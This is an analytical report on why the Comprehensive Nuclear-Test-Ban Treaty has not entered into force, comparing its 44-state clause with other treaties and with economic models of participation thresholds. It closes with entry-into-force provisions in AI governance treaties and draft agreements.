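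The United States has come close to doing the same with the test ban. In 2018 it announced that it would not seek ratification, but that covered only what one administration would ask of the Senate, and the country stayed in the Commission. Its October 2025 statement that it was "not currently" pursuing ratification is an even weaker renunciation. Russia, which remains a signatory, also still has the duty.

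### What has to wait for entry into force

The Commission can detect a suspicious event, but it cannot send inspectors to the site. Once the treaty is in force, any party can request an inspection. If the Executive Council approves, inspectors should arrive within about a week of the request, and the state concerned cannot refuse them.

To prepare for inspections, the Commission keeps a list of about 240 trained stand-ins for future inspectors and has held two full-scale exercises. For the 2008 exercise, it flew 40 inspectors and about 50 tonnes of equipment to the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where the inspectors investigated a fictional country that blamed an earthquake for the seismic signal. The Commission planned a third exercise in Sri Lanka for 2025, but moved it to Namibia for 2026 after Sri Lanka withdrew as host.

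No one can yet rule on a violation under the treaty, because the Executive Council and the Conference of the States Parties do not exist. Under Article V, they could suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures or take a grave case to the United Nations. For now, the Commission circulates its data and each government draws its own conclusions. The Security Council can act without the treaty, but its five permanent members can veto any action against themselves.

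### Money

The Commission has few ways to make its members pay. The Washington Times (2007) reported in May that the United States had lost its vote in the Commission after accumulating $38 million in unpaid dues since 2002. The US share was nearly a quarter of the annual budget of about $100 million. Johnson adds that the Bush administration withheld money for work on inspections for several years. A signatory that opposed ratification could therefore choose which parts of the Commission's work to fund.

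Payments fell again in 2025. The Commission bills its members partly in dollars and partly in euros. By the end of 2024 it had collected 95.4% of that year's dollar dues and 93.4% of the euro dues. For 2025 the year-end figures were 84.3% and 83.5%, and only 104 states had paid in full. If the dues roughly matched the budget, about $13 million and €9.5 million were unpaid.

In late 2025 the members also froze the budget for two years, with no allowance for inflation. The 2026 total is $139.3 million, the same as in 2025, at the Commission's accounting rate of one dollar to the euro. Many stations are ageing. The Commission has put off replacing major equipment by extending its life, but warns that it cannot keep running equipment past its useful life. To help, members gave up $12.4 million of an earlier surplus as a one-time contribution, including $9.9 million for station upkeep.

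In May 2026 the European Union said in its *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session* (2026) that payments had improved slightly since December. It was also concerned about the freeze's effect on the stations and asked for contingency plans in case dues remained unpaid. In August the EU was still urging countries to pay their arrears, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

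Entry into force would not solve this problem. The treaty would then oblige members to pay their dues, but under Article II a member would lose its vote only once its arrears reached two full years' dues. The Commission's present rule, under which the United States lost its vote, sets the limit at one year's dues.

### Nuclear tests before and after 1996

Governments set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions between July 1945 and September 1996. In the thirty years since, there have been ten known tests: two by India, two by Pakistan and six by North Korea. This counts devices fired together as one test. Counting every device that India and Pakistan announced would bring the total to 17. Either way, the average has fallen from about 40 a year to less than one.

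| State | Last known test | Position on the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, now Russia | October 1990 | Signed, ratification revoked |
| United Kingdom | November 1991 | Ratified |
| United States | September 1992 | Signed |
| France | January 1996 | Ratified |
| China | July 1996 | Signed |
| India | May 1998 | Never signed |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | Never signed |
| North Korea | September 2017 | Never signed |

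The treaty deserves only some of the credit for ending nuclear tests, because the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had all stopped testing before negotiations opened in January 1994. The end of the Cold War and political pressure at home better explain their decisions. The treaty probably mattered more to France and China. Both said during the talks that they needed some final tests to gather enough data to stop for good, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026). They completed those tests in the eight months before the treaty opened for signature, so they seem to have treated the prospective ban as a deadline.

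Computer simulation is part of the reason the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have not resumed testing. Johnson describes well-funded programmes for studying warheads without exploding them as what weapons establishments demanded in return for supporting the ban. These programmes weaken the case for testing whether or not a treaty exists. But governments built them up partly because they expected a ban, so simulation and the treaty are not fully separate causes.

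The United States has another reason not to resume full tests. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, agreed that if it did, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. It has carried out more than half of all nuclear tests, so it has the most to lose from a new round. This argument does not apply to China, which has tested about 45 times and would learn more from each new explosion. China's restraint is therefore better evidence that the treaty, or the political consequences of breaking it, has had some effect. That evidence would be weaker if American accusations of secret Chinese tests proved correct.

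Every known nuclear test since 1996 was by a country that had not signed the treaty. This is weak evidence that signing prevents tests, because countries that want to test have a reason not to sign, as India's behaviour in 1996 suggests. India also later adopted its own moratorium and has kept it without signing. The record is consistent with the view that politics ended most testing and the treaty has made it harder to resume.

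### The dispute since October 2025

On 30 October 2025, President Trump announced on social media that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons. It does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people took the order to mean explosive tests, and others thought it referred to missiles. Later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not settle the matter.

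Three days later Trump told CBS that other countries were testing and the United States was the only one that was not. Admiral Richard Correll, his choice to head US Strategic Command, said that neither China nor Russia was testing nuclear weapons. Lederer reported that Russia and China deny the accusations. Late in 2025 Russia also threatened to resume testing.

In 2026 the United States made a more specific charge, that China had carried out a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a talk on 9 October, Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball said that data from the Commission's network and other civilian seismic stations were inconclusive. He argued that a short-notice inspection would have been possible if the treaty had been in force.

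Had the treaty been in force, an on-site inspection could have helped test Washington's charge that China carried out a nuclear explosion in 2020, but another state would have had to request one that year. Xenon-133, a radioactive gas that can reveal a nuclear explosion, loses half its quantity to decay about every five days, and Washington did not make its charge public until more than five years after the event. Thirty members of the Executive Council would also have had to agree that a faint seismic signal justified sending a team into a Chinese military site. An inspection in 2026 could still have looked for tunnels and longer-lived radioactive material, but it would have been less likely to give a clear answer.

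The United States is meanwhile trying to improve its own detection of nuclear tests. Trevithick (2026) reported on 1 October, in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, that the country had used ordinary explosives to imitate a "decoupled" test, in which a government sets off a nuclear device in a large underground cavity that muffles the seismic signal.

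No government is known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion since the dispute began. Kimball said on 10 September, in a talk published as the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), that the Trump administration had taken no active steps towards a test this year, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. In Moscow, Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported that officials blamed the United States for the treaty's failure to take effect. The newspaper also said the Trump administration's approach had put the voluntary moratorium in doubt.

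The norm has held so far, and neither Trump nor Vladimir Putin has claimed a right to test first, which is some evidence of its strength. Trump justified his order by what other countries were supposedly doing, and Putin said in 2023 that Russia would test only if the United States did so first. But this also makes accusations of cheating dangerous, because a government can use them to justify its own test, whether or not it believes them.

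The nuclear powers could reduce that risk without waiting for the treaty. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads, suggested that the United States, Russia and China bring radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments. Observers could then confirm that no chain reaction had taken place. Campaign groups had proposed similar measures in 2005, when some governments called them premature. Kimball was still asking for them in October 2026.

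### Conferences and amendment

To address delays, Article XIV provides for conferences on speeding up ratification. The fourteenth met in New York on 26 September 2025, five weeks before Trump's announcement. Each conference calls on the missing states to join, and between meetings the participating states appoint coordinators and lobby governments. Ramaker, who had chaired the final year of negotiations, became the ratifying states' special representative in 2003.

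This work can help where a government supports the treaty but has not got round to ratifying it, but it has done little with governments that have chosen to stay out. The last seven conferences, from 2013 to 2025, brought in no Annex 2 states. The United States, India and North Korea stayed away from the conferences for some years.

Ratifying states had some leverage outside the conferences. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control exports of nuclear technology, opened civilian nuclear trade to India. Johnson noted that some members wanted India to join the test ban in return, but the United States did not back the condition and the deal went through without it. She suggested that individual suppliers could still insist on it in their own contracts. She also thought states might one day withhold the network's civilian benefits, such as data for tsunami warnings, from countries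 blocking entry into force.

Amending Article XIV would address the obstacle directly, but until the treaty is in force, supporters would need a separate agreement to amend it. Many of the 179 ratifying states would probably need their parliaments to approve that agreement, because the parliaments had approved a treaty that would bind their states only once all 44 listed states had ratified it. New talks would also let governments reopen other parts of the text. The ratifying states have not tried to amend the article.

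### Provisional application

Provisional application would leave Article XIV as it is and let willing states apply the rest of the treaty among themselves. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows this if a treaty provides for it or if "the negotiating States have in some other manner so agreed". The test-ban treaty does not provide for it because Austria's 1995 proposal failed. States would therefore need a new agreement.

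Johnson includes a draft of one in her history for UNIDIR. It would work as follows:

1. The participating states would apply every part of the treaty except Article XIV.
2. Any state that had signed and ratified would take part unless it notified the depositary that it did not consent.
3. A state that had only signed could join by sending a notice.
4. All signatories would go on paying their agreed share, even if they did not take part, unless they gave notice of a change.
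5. The arrangement would end when the treaty entered into force. A state could leave earlier on the same terms as the treaty sets for withdrawal.

A special conference of ratifying states could negotiate the agreement under its own voting rules, which would avoid the consensus rule of the Article XIV conferences. The General Assembly could then endorse the agreement by majority vote.

India was one of the negotiating states and could argue that Article 25 requires its agreement. The reply is that the arrangement would bind only states that accepted it, not India. Automatically including states that have ratified is harder to defend, because it treats their silence as consent to be bound earlier than they had agreed. Johnson thinks most of these states would need no new legislation, but any state could opt out if its own law required a vote.

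Johnson wanted to keep provisional application as a last resort. She was writing in 2009, when President Obama had just taken office and full entry into force seemed possible. She advised concentrating on the nine holdouts of the time, and turning to provisional application only if most of them had ratified and one or two still refused. She suggested making that decision around 2012. Provisional application would then, she argued, stop one isolated government from vetoing a ban that nearly everyone else had accepted. If a country tested after that, a treaty in provisional force would help to restrain others from following and give the United Nations a stronger legal basis for acting against that country.

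The situation she described has never arisen, because nine ratifications are still missing. Today the arrangement would cover at most two nuclear-armed states, Britain and France, unless others opted in. Inspectors could not visit the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, or the American and Russian test sites, without those governments' agreement. Under Johnson's draft a US president could opt in without asking the Senate, but bypassing the Senate would be provocative because it has voted against the treaty. The arrangement could also harm the Commission, which now draws money and data from all its members, including the United States, China and Russia. Some of them might pay less towards an organisation that had become a working treaty body without them.

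These are good reasons not to apply the treaty provisionally now. But Johnson's condition would make ratifying states wait until only one or two holdouts remain, so the larger powers could block provisional application as well as the treaty by not ratifying. There would also be little time to negotiate a protocol if a government did test, before others responded. Ratifying states could agree on the protocol's text in advance and decide later whether to use it.

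## Comparing the record of other treaties

Few treaties have needed a rescue plan like Johnson's, because most drafters chose a condition for entry into force that supporting states could meet on their own. The table compares the 44-state clause with eight others. The last column lists important states that the treaty did not bind when it entered into force.

| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Opened for signature | In force | Important states outside at that moment |
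|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | 8 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | France, China |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco | Every state in the region and several outside powers, but each state can waive this for itself | 14 February 1967 | 22 April 1968, for two states | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Cuba |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan |
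| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 11 ratifications, covering two-thirds of 1986 consumption of the chemicals concerned | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | China, India |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | Russia, Iran, Pakistan, Egypt, Israel, Syria, North Korea |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | 24 September 1996 | Not in force | Nine of the 44 have no ratification in place |
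| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | 55 ratifications, covering 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 16 March 1998 | 16 February 2005 | United States, Australia |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 55 ratifications, covering 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | 22 April 2016 | 4 November 2016 | Russia, Japan, Iran, Turkey |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Any 50 states | 20 September 2017 | 22 January 2021 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

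A treaty that names states can still enter into force quickly. The Partial Test Ban Treaty took nine weeks, less than any other treaty in the table, because the three states it named had written it themselves. They chose not to name France, which had been testing since 1960, or China, which was about to start, and neither has ever joined. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear-weapon states but named only three of them in its entry-into-force clause. The other two, France and China, joined in 1992, so a clause naming all five would have delayed the treaty by 22 years.

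The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer comparison, because the Conference on Disarmament drafted it only four years before the test ban. Egypt, Israel and North Korea still have not joined, and all three are among the 44 states listed in Annex 2 of the test-ban treaty. If the convention had required those 44 states to ratify, it would not be in force today.

These comparisons assume that governments would have ratified on the same dates under a different clause. Comparing the treaties with one another is even riskier, because there are only nine and drafters tend to require ratification by particular states when the absence of one could make the treaty worthless to the others. Ratification of such treaties would probably be slow under any clause. The treaties also differ in how much states had to give up. The 50 states that brought the 2017 prohibition treaty into force had no nuclear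 weapons, and the three powers named in the 1963 treaty could go on testing underground. The table therefore cannot show how much delay a strict clause causes.

States have to meet a treaty's condition for entry into force only once. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty normally stays in force even if its membership later falls below the number needed for entry into force. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, and the agreement still binds its other parties. The test ban has not yet entered into force, so Russia moved it further from taking effect by revoking its ratification in 2023.

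### The Chemical Weapons Convention and the US Senate

Hungary deposited the 65th ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention on 31 October 1996. The convention would then enter into force 180 days later, on 29 April 1997, whether or not the United States and Russia, which had the two largest stockpiles, had joined.

The Clinton administration had asked the Senate in September to put off its vote. Spring (1997) says in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that the administration did so because it expected to lose. Hungary's ratification made further delay harmful to the United States. In May the members would elect the new organisation's Executive Council, and from 2000 the convention would stop them trading certain chemicals with countries outside it. American chemical manufacturers lobbied for ratification, and one senator urged his colleagues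 to let the United States join "as an original party" (Congressional Record, govinfo).

On 24 April the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Ratifies CWC* (1997). The senators also struck out a condition that would have acted as a named-state clause by delaying American ratification until Russia ratified.

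Spring called the deadline "artificial", since the United States could ratify at any time after 29 April. He was right about the law, but a late member would have missed the first elections. It is harder to tell how many votes the deadline changed. Clinton had won re-election in November, and his administration made concessions to Republican leaders, including a reorganisation of the State Department. The convention also required less of the United States than the test ban did, because a 1985 law already required the army to destroy most of its chemical weapons. The deadline certainly forced the Senate to vote that spring, but it may not be the reason the convention won a majority.

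The same deadline did not prompt Russia to ratify. On 25 April the lower house of its parliament postponed ratification, citing "very difficult economic conditions", RFE/RL reported. Russia ratified on 5 November, in the same fortnight as Pakistan and Iran. None of the three could block the convention by waiting, and its organisation was already making decisions without them. That may have encouraged them to join, though each had other reasons too.

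India ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on 3 September 1996 without waiting for Pakistan, a week before the General Assembly adopted the test ban over India's objections. The treaties' different entry-into-force clauses cannot fully explain why India joined one and opposed the other. The convention banned chemical weapons for every member on the same terms, while India's main complaint about nuclear treaties was that they let five states keep their weapons.

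### Kyoto and Russia's veto

The Kyoto Protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. According to the UN Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, Article 25 required 55 ratifications for the protocol to enter into force, including enough industrialised countries to cover 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Industrialised countries could block the protocol only if those staying out accounted for more than 45% of these emissions. The United States accounted for 36% and Russia for 17.4%, so neither could block it alone.

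In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, which needed ratification by countries with at least 55% of the emissions counted toward its entry into force. The remaining countries had about 64%, but only 46.5% without Russia, so Russia gained a veto without any change to the text. Australia's refusal to ratify in June 2002 would have given Japan (8.5%) and Germany (7.4%) a veto each, but both had already ratified.

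Russia had little to lose by joining. Kyoto capped its emissions at their 1990 level, but the collapse of Soviet industry had since cut them by more than a quarter, leaving Russia with spare allowances to sell. McLean and Stone, in *The Kyoto Protocol*, describe how it won still better terms in 2001, when negotiators in Marrakesh nearly doubled its credit for carbon absorbed by managed forests.

Yet Russia waited three more years. *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* (Henry and Sundstrom, 2007), which draws on interviews with fourteen people in Moscow and Washington, gives two main reasons. Some prominent Russian scientists and economists opposed the protocol, and President Putin could expect rewards from other governments if he kept them guessing. In 2002 his ministers promised ratification. But in December 2003 his economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, told reporters that Russia could not ratify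 it "in its current form", according to Dawn's *Russia hints at pulling out of Kyoto treaty*.

In return for ratifying Kyoto, Putin wanted Russia to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). The European Union could block this, and was demanding that Russia first raise its domestic gas prices to world levels. In April 2004 the Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American think tank, called Kyoto "a big, valuable card" for Russia and suggested that the EU settle for price rises of about 20% a year for five or six years. The following month the EU dropped its demand for world prices and agreed to support Russia's entry. Putin denied a formal bargain but said the EU's flexibility would help Kyoto. Russia deposited its ratification on 18 November 2004, and the protocol took effect 90 days later.

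Russia's veto delayed the protocol by about two and a half years, counting from May 2002, when Iceland's ratification met the requirement for 55 countries. The delay did little direct harm, since the emission limits applied only from 2008. The concession on gas was stranger, because McLean and Stone note that raising Russian gas prices to world levels would have cut emissions far more than Russia's membership of Kyoto did. An economist at a Moscow investment bank told Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, that Russia had given up nothing very significant in the deal. But Russia also had to satisfy other WTO members, and it did not join until 2012.

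McLean and Stone also tested statistically whether countries with more domestic obstacles to ratification got better terms at Kyoto and Marrakesh, and found no such pattern. This is consistent with Russia's use of its veto, because the test measured domestic resistance, and Putin's party controlled parliament. He had leverage because the other countries needed Russia's 17.4%. Most countries in the study were easy to replace and had no similar leverage.

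The Paris Agreement's 55% threshold for entry into force was a share of global emissions. The United States and China together produced about 38%, so the agreement could have entered into force even if both had stayed out.

### The waiver in the Treaty of Tlatelolco

On paper, the 1967 treaty that made Latin America and the Caribbean a nuclear-weapon-free zone had a condition as strict as the test ban's. Article 28, in the text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, required four things:

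1. Every eligible state in the region had to ratify.
2. Outside powers with territories in the region had to ratify a protocol covering them.
3. The nuclear-weapon states had to ratify another protocol, promising to respect the zone.
4. The members had to conclude inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The second paragraph of the article let any signatory waive some or all of these requirements for itself by declaration. The treaty then took effect only for the states that had done so. Once there were eleven of them, they could set up the treaty's agency.

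Mexico and El Salvador were the first two states to use the waiver. Military Wiki dates the treaty's entry into force to El Salvador's waiver on 22 April 1968, and the agency began work the following year. Without the waiver, the treaty could not have bound anyone before October 2002, when Cuba became the last state in the region to ratify.

Brazil used the article differently. It ratified the treaty in January 1968 but waived none of the article's conditions, so the treaty did not bind it until 30 May 1994, according to the list of parties in *Treaty of Tlatelolco*, an online reference article. Chile did the same from 1974 to 1994. Argentina signed in 1967 and ratified only in 1994. Until then, Argentina and Brazil, the two countries in the region best able to build a bomb, both ran nuclear programmes that were partly closed to international inspectors.

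The waiver therefore let willing states go ahead, but for a quarter of a century it did not restrain Argentina and Brazil, the two states that mattered most. Their return to civilian rule and a 1991 agreement to inspect each other's facilities probably did more to change their policies. On 26 August 1992, they and Chile issued a joint statement on bringing the treaty into force for themselves, which the IAEA circulated as the *Declaration By the Governments of Argentina, Brazil and Chile*. The same day, the treaty's members amended its inspection rules to meet their concerns. The three countries could still bargain over the terms on which they joined, but the waiver meant that Mexico did not have to wait for them.

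This design suited a treaty whose early members risked little. Mexico did not become less safe by renouncing nuclear weapons before Brazil did. Pakistan would have seen much more risk in joining a test ban without India. A waiver of this kind would not have forced Pakistan to go first, but it would have let India and Pakistan wait for each other indefinitely.

### Why a threshold can stop free-riding

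Economists have studied minimum participation clauses mainly in environmental treaties, where the usual problem is free-riding. A country that stays out of an ozone treaty still benefits when others cut their pollution, and it avoids the cost of cutting its own. Scott Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) starts from the fact that no authority above states can make them join or comply, so a treaty has to work through its members' own incentives. Barrett adds that punishing an outsider often hurts the countries that punish it.

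A threshold changes those incentives by making members' duties depend on how many countries have joined. *International Climate Change Agreements*, a summary by the United Nations climate panel (IPCC), explains how. While a treaty is two or more ratifications short, ratifying places no burden on a country and has no immediate effect. When the treaty is one short, the next country to decide is pivotal, because its ratification would put everyone's duties into effect. That country can no longer stay out and benefit from the others' efforts, because the others have no duties under the treaty unless it joins.

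This example uses payoffs from a laboratory experiment in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011). Six states each start with 10 points. A state that cuts pollution loses its 10 points, and every state, including that one, gains 4.5. If *s* states cut pollution, each of them ends up with 4.5*s* points and each of the others with 10 + 4.5*s*.

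| States that cut | Points for each state that cuts | Points for each state that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 19 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 23.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 28 |
| 5 | 22.5 | 32.5 |
| 6 | 27 | – |

With no threshold, a state always gains 5.5 points by dropping out. If all six are cutting, for example, one that leaves gets 32.5 points instead of 27. But if all six leave, each gets 10 points.

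Now suppose the treaty takes effect only if all six join. A state that refuses gets 10 points, because the others are then free not to cut. If it joins, it gets 27. It now loses 17 points by refusing, so all six have good reason to join.

### Hold-up

The same rule lets each state demand payment for ratifying. If the treaty needs six states and five have joined, those five would gain 17 points each, or 85 in total, from the last ratification. The sixth can threaten to refuse unless they pay it to join, which economists call hold-up. If the sixth state would also gain 17 points, the threat may well be a bluff. It is more believable from a state that would lose by joining.

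Suppose the sixth state cares less about pollution and gets only 1 point from each state's cut. In a treaty of six it would have 6 points, 4 fewer than with no treaty. It would need at least 4 more points to join, but it could demand up to 85.

Lowering the threshold to five weakens the sixth state's position. The other five can now go ahead alone with 22.5 points each, and would gain only 4.5 each if the sixth joined. The most they would together give it to join therefore falls from 85 points to 22.5. The least it would accept rises from 4 points to 9, because it now gets 15 points as an outsider. The five can still offer enough to bring it in.

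A threshold of five reduces the hold-up problem but also shifts it, because if the sixth state stays out, each of the other five can block the treaty. With a threshold of four, the treaty could do without one of those five, but each would then want to be the one that stays out, since it would get 28 points instead of 18. Lowering the threshold to guard against hold-up therefore also allows free-riding.

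A threshold of all six has a further difficulty. If one state refused, the other five would do better to drop the clause and start again. A state that expects them to do so has no reason to fear that its refusal will end the treaty. The IPCC concludes that in most cases the threat to do nothing if the threshold is not met is not credible. It adds that treaties usually end up with more members than their threshold requires, and the later members were never needed to bring the treaty into force. A clause may simply help governments to coordinate by letting each of them know when enough others have committed.

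For thirty years, the test ban's supporters have kept the requirement that all 44 named states ratify, so the threat to go without a treaty was credible enough. The threat failed because several of those states did not want the treaty, or did not want it enough. Some governments, such as Pakistan's, would also be worse off going ahead without a rival than having no treaty, whereas the five willing states in the example still gain if they go ahead without the sixth. Barrett separates free-riding from coordination problems, in which each party wants to do what the others do. For a state in Pakistan's position, a threshold that includes its rival offers protection but also gives the rival a veto.

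Other economists have asked which threshold governments would choose. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (2009), show that all countries may agree on a threshold even when some do not intend to sign, because those that stay out benefit from a treaty among the rest. India's offer in August 1996 to let any 65 states bring the test ban into force fits this finding, although India also wanted to avoid blame for delay.

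*Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2009) models a treaty among countries that differ from one another. In the model, requiring every country to join is most efficient, but a country with enough bargaining power can get a rule that leaves it free to stay out. India tried to get such a rule and failed. It could block the text in Geneva, but Britain, Russia and China cared more about having India on the list of 44 required states than about the Conference's approval.

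Thresholds are only one way to deal with free-riders. The Montreal Protocol restricted members' trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with outsiders, and from 1990 it offered poorer members money to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the protocol was in force. Barrett argues that the trade restrictions were credible because members had their own reason to impose them, since production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the protocol.

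### Thresholds in the laboratory

McEvoy and colleagues tested the theory on 72 people, in groups of six that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, players had a minute to vote on how many members an agreement would need, and the most popular number became the rule. They then had a minute to decide whether to join. Everyone could see how many others had joined or refused, so players knew when their own choice was decisive. If too few joined, nobody paid or benefited.

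In half the groups, every contribution was worth making, as in the example above. These groups chose a threshold of six in 86 of 120 rounds, and all six players then joined in 82 of those 86. Overall, the groups earned 87.5% of the possible maximum. Three earlier experiments with similar incentives but no minimum membership rule found averages of 22%, 57.9% and 60.5%. The comparison is rough because those experiments also differed in other ways.

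The other groups had a harder problem because only the first three contributions produced any benefit, so the group earned most if three players contributed and three did not. Under a threshold of three, each member would get 13.5 points and each outsider 23.5. The groups adopted that threshold in 59 of 120 rounds, but the three-member agreement formed in only 28 of them. In most of the failures, a player who could have completed the agreement gave up 3.5 points by refusing to join. Eighteen of these refusals came from players who had voted for the threshold of three.

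McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of inequality. Some players preferred no agreement to one in which others earned 10 points more for doing nothing. Such a player may still vote for a threshold of three, hoping that others will contribute, and then refuse when the decision falls to them. The results fit that explanation, but they come from only twelve groups. The players could also vote again a minute after a failure, while governments negotiating a treaty rarely get another chance so soon.

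The experiment gives good evidence that a high threshold can stop free-riding among people who would all gain from an agreement. It could not test hold-up, because the players could not pay one another to join. It also had no player like India in 1996, which expected to lose from the treaty. In the example, under a threshold of six, the state that gets 1 point from each cut has 10 points if it refuses and 6 if it joins, so making it pivotal does not give it a reason to join unless the others pay it.

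## Which states an AI treaty would need, and what existing texts require

Governments have opened one binding treaty on AI for signature, and researchers have drafted stricter ones. None of these texts names particular states that must ratify it before it takes effect, although most of the drafts would achieve little without the United States and China.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. Each party carries out the convention's principles through its own laws, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the convention lets parties choose how to cover private companies. Parties must assess the risks AI systems pose to human rights and democracy, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium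 or a ban. The convention does not limit how powerful an AI system may be.

Five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, must ratify the Council's convention before it can enter into force under Article 30. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait.

The European Union ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed no other ratification as of 23 October 2026. The EU counts towards the five ratifications the convention needs to enter into force, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because it is not a member. Its 27 countries are members, but none has signed separately.

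The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from the 15 member states that have signed in their own names. These states include the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, as well as some very small countries. Ratification by Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay would be enough to bring the convention into force. If the last of the four ratified on 15 December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

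The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified. China has not signed, and at present it cannot. Article 30 opens signature only to the Council's members, the EU and the outside countries that helped to draft the text, and China was not one of them. Once the convention is in force, the Council can invite other countries to join, but only if every party agrees, so a single party could keep China out.

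The AI convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, but it had just one two years after it opened for signature. The test ban had 21 at the same point. The AI convention's entry-into-force clause cannot be causing the delay, since almost any small group of signatories could meet it. The more likely cause is that governments see little urgency in a treaty of general principles.

### What the drafts require

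The stricter drafts mostly rely on a compute cap, a limit on how much computing power a developer may use to train an AI system. The usual measure is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulation of those above 10²¹. Its condition for entry into force is the loosest of all, because it would take effect 60 days after any two states ratified it. If the United States and China ratified first, the cap would bind both about two months later. Fiji and Malta could also bring it into force, but it would then bind only two countries with no large AI developers.

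Even that would have some effect, because the parties would have to meet in Geneva within a year to review the cap and to negotiate an agency to enforce the treaty. A few early members with nothing at stake would do some of this work before other countries joined.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, expects artificial superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI governance researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval for training above 10²² FLOP, and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored buildings.

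MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists fifteen articles in the agreement, the last on withdrawal and none on entry into force. This gap is awkward because several duties depend on when the agreement takes effect. Members would have 120 days from entry into force to find and register their chips, and a review conference would follow after three years. Models trained before the agreement took effect would be subject to a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training.

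The draft does name the United States and China in the articles on how the agreement works. They would be the first two members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus and whose members would pay the budget. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every training run above 10²² FLOP in writing, on the spot. The agreement could not work as written if either country stayed out, yet nothing in the text stops it from taking effect without one of them. Nor does the text say how the Council would run if a founding seat were empty.

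An online version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and depends less on the two powers. It has a fifteen-seat council that decides mostly by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the treaty's members would elect the other ten. The quorum is ten, so the council could meet and vote without any of the five permanent members. This version also has no article on entry into force.

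Scher and colleagues describe their text as an illustration and expect negotiators to settle the details. They also sketch a hypothetical path to an agreement. The United States and China would issue a joint declaration, then exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems, and then lead talks on binding limits as other countries joined in. The two would therefore have agreed on much of the text before anyone needed a clause to delay the treaty until they joined, much as three nuclear powers did with the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963.

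In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed earlier proposals and recommended a new treaty. Government safety institutes would audit AI models above a compute threshold, and members would have to pause development of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. They write that the parties "would need to include the US and China" for the treaty to be effective, but their list of provisions does not make the two countries' participation a condition.

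In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how such an agreement should end, and to do so he assumes that its members are China and the NATO countries, 33 states in all. He uses this group as a pessimistic case and thinks it more likely that every country able to host frontier development would join. Finke does not offer the group as a list of required states, and it would be a poor guide to one because it includes Albania and Iceland but leaves out Japan, South Korea and India.

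| Text | Condition for entry into force | Role of the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
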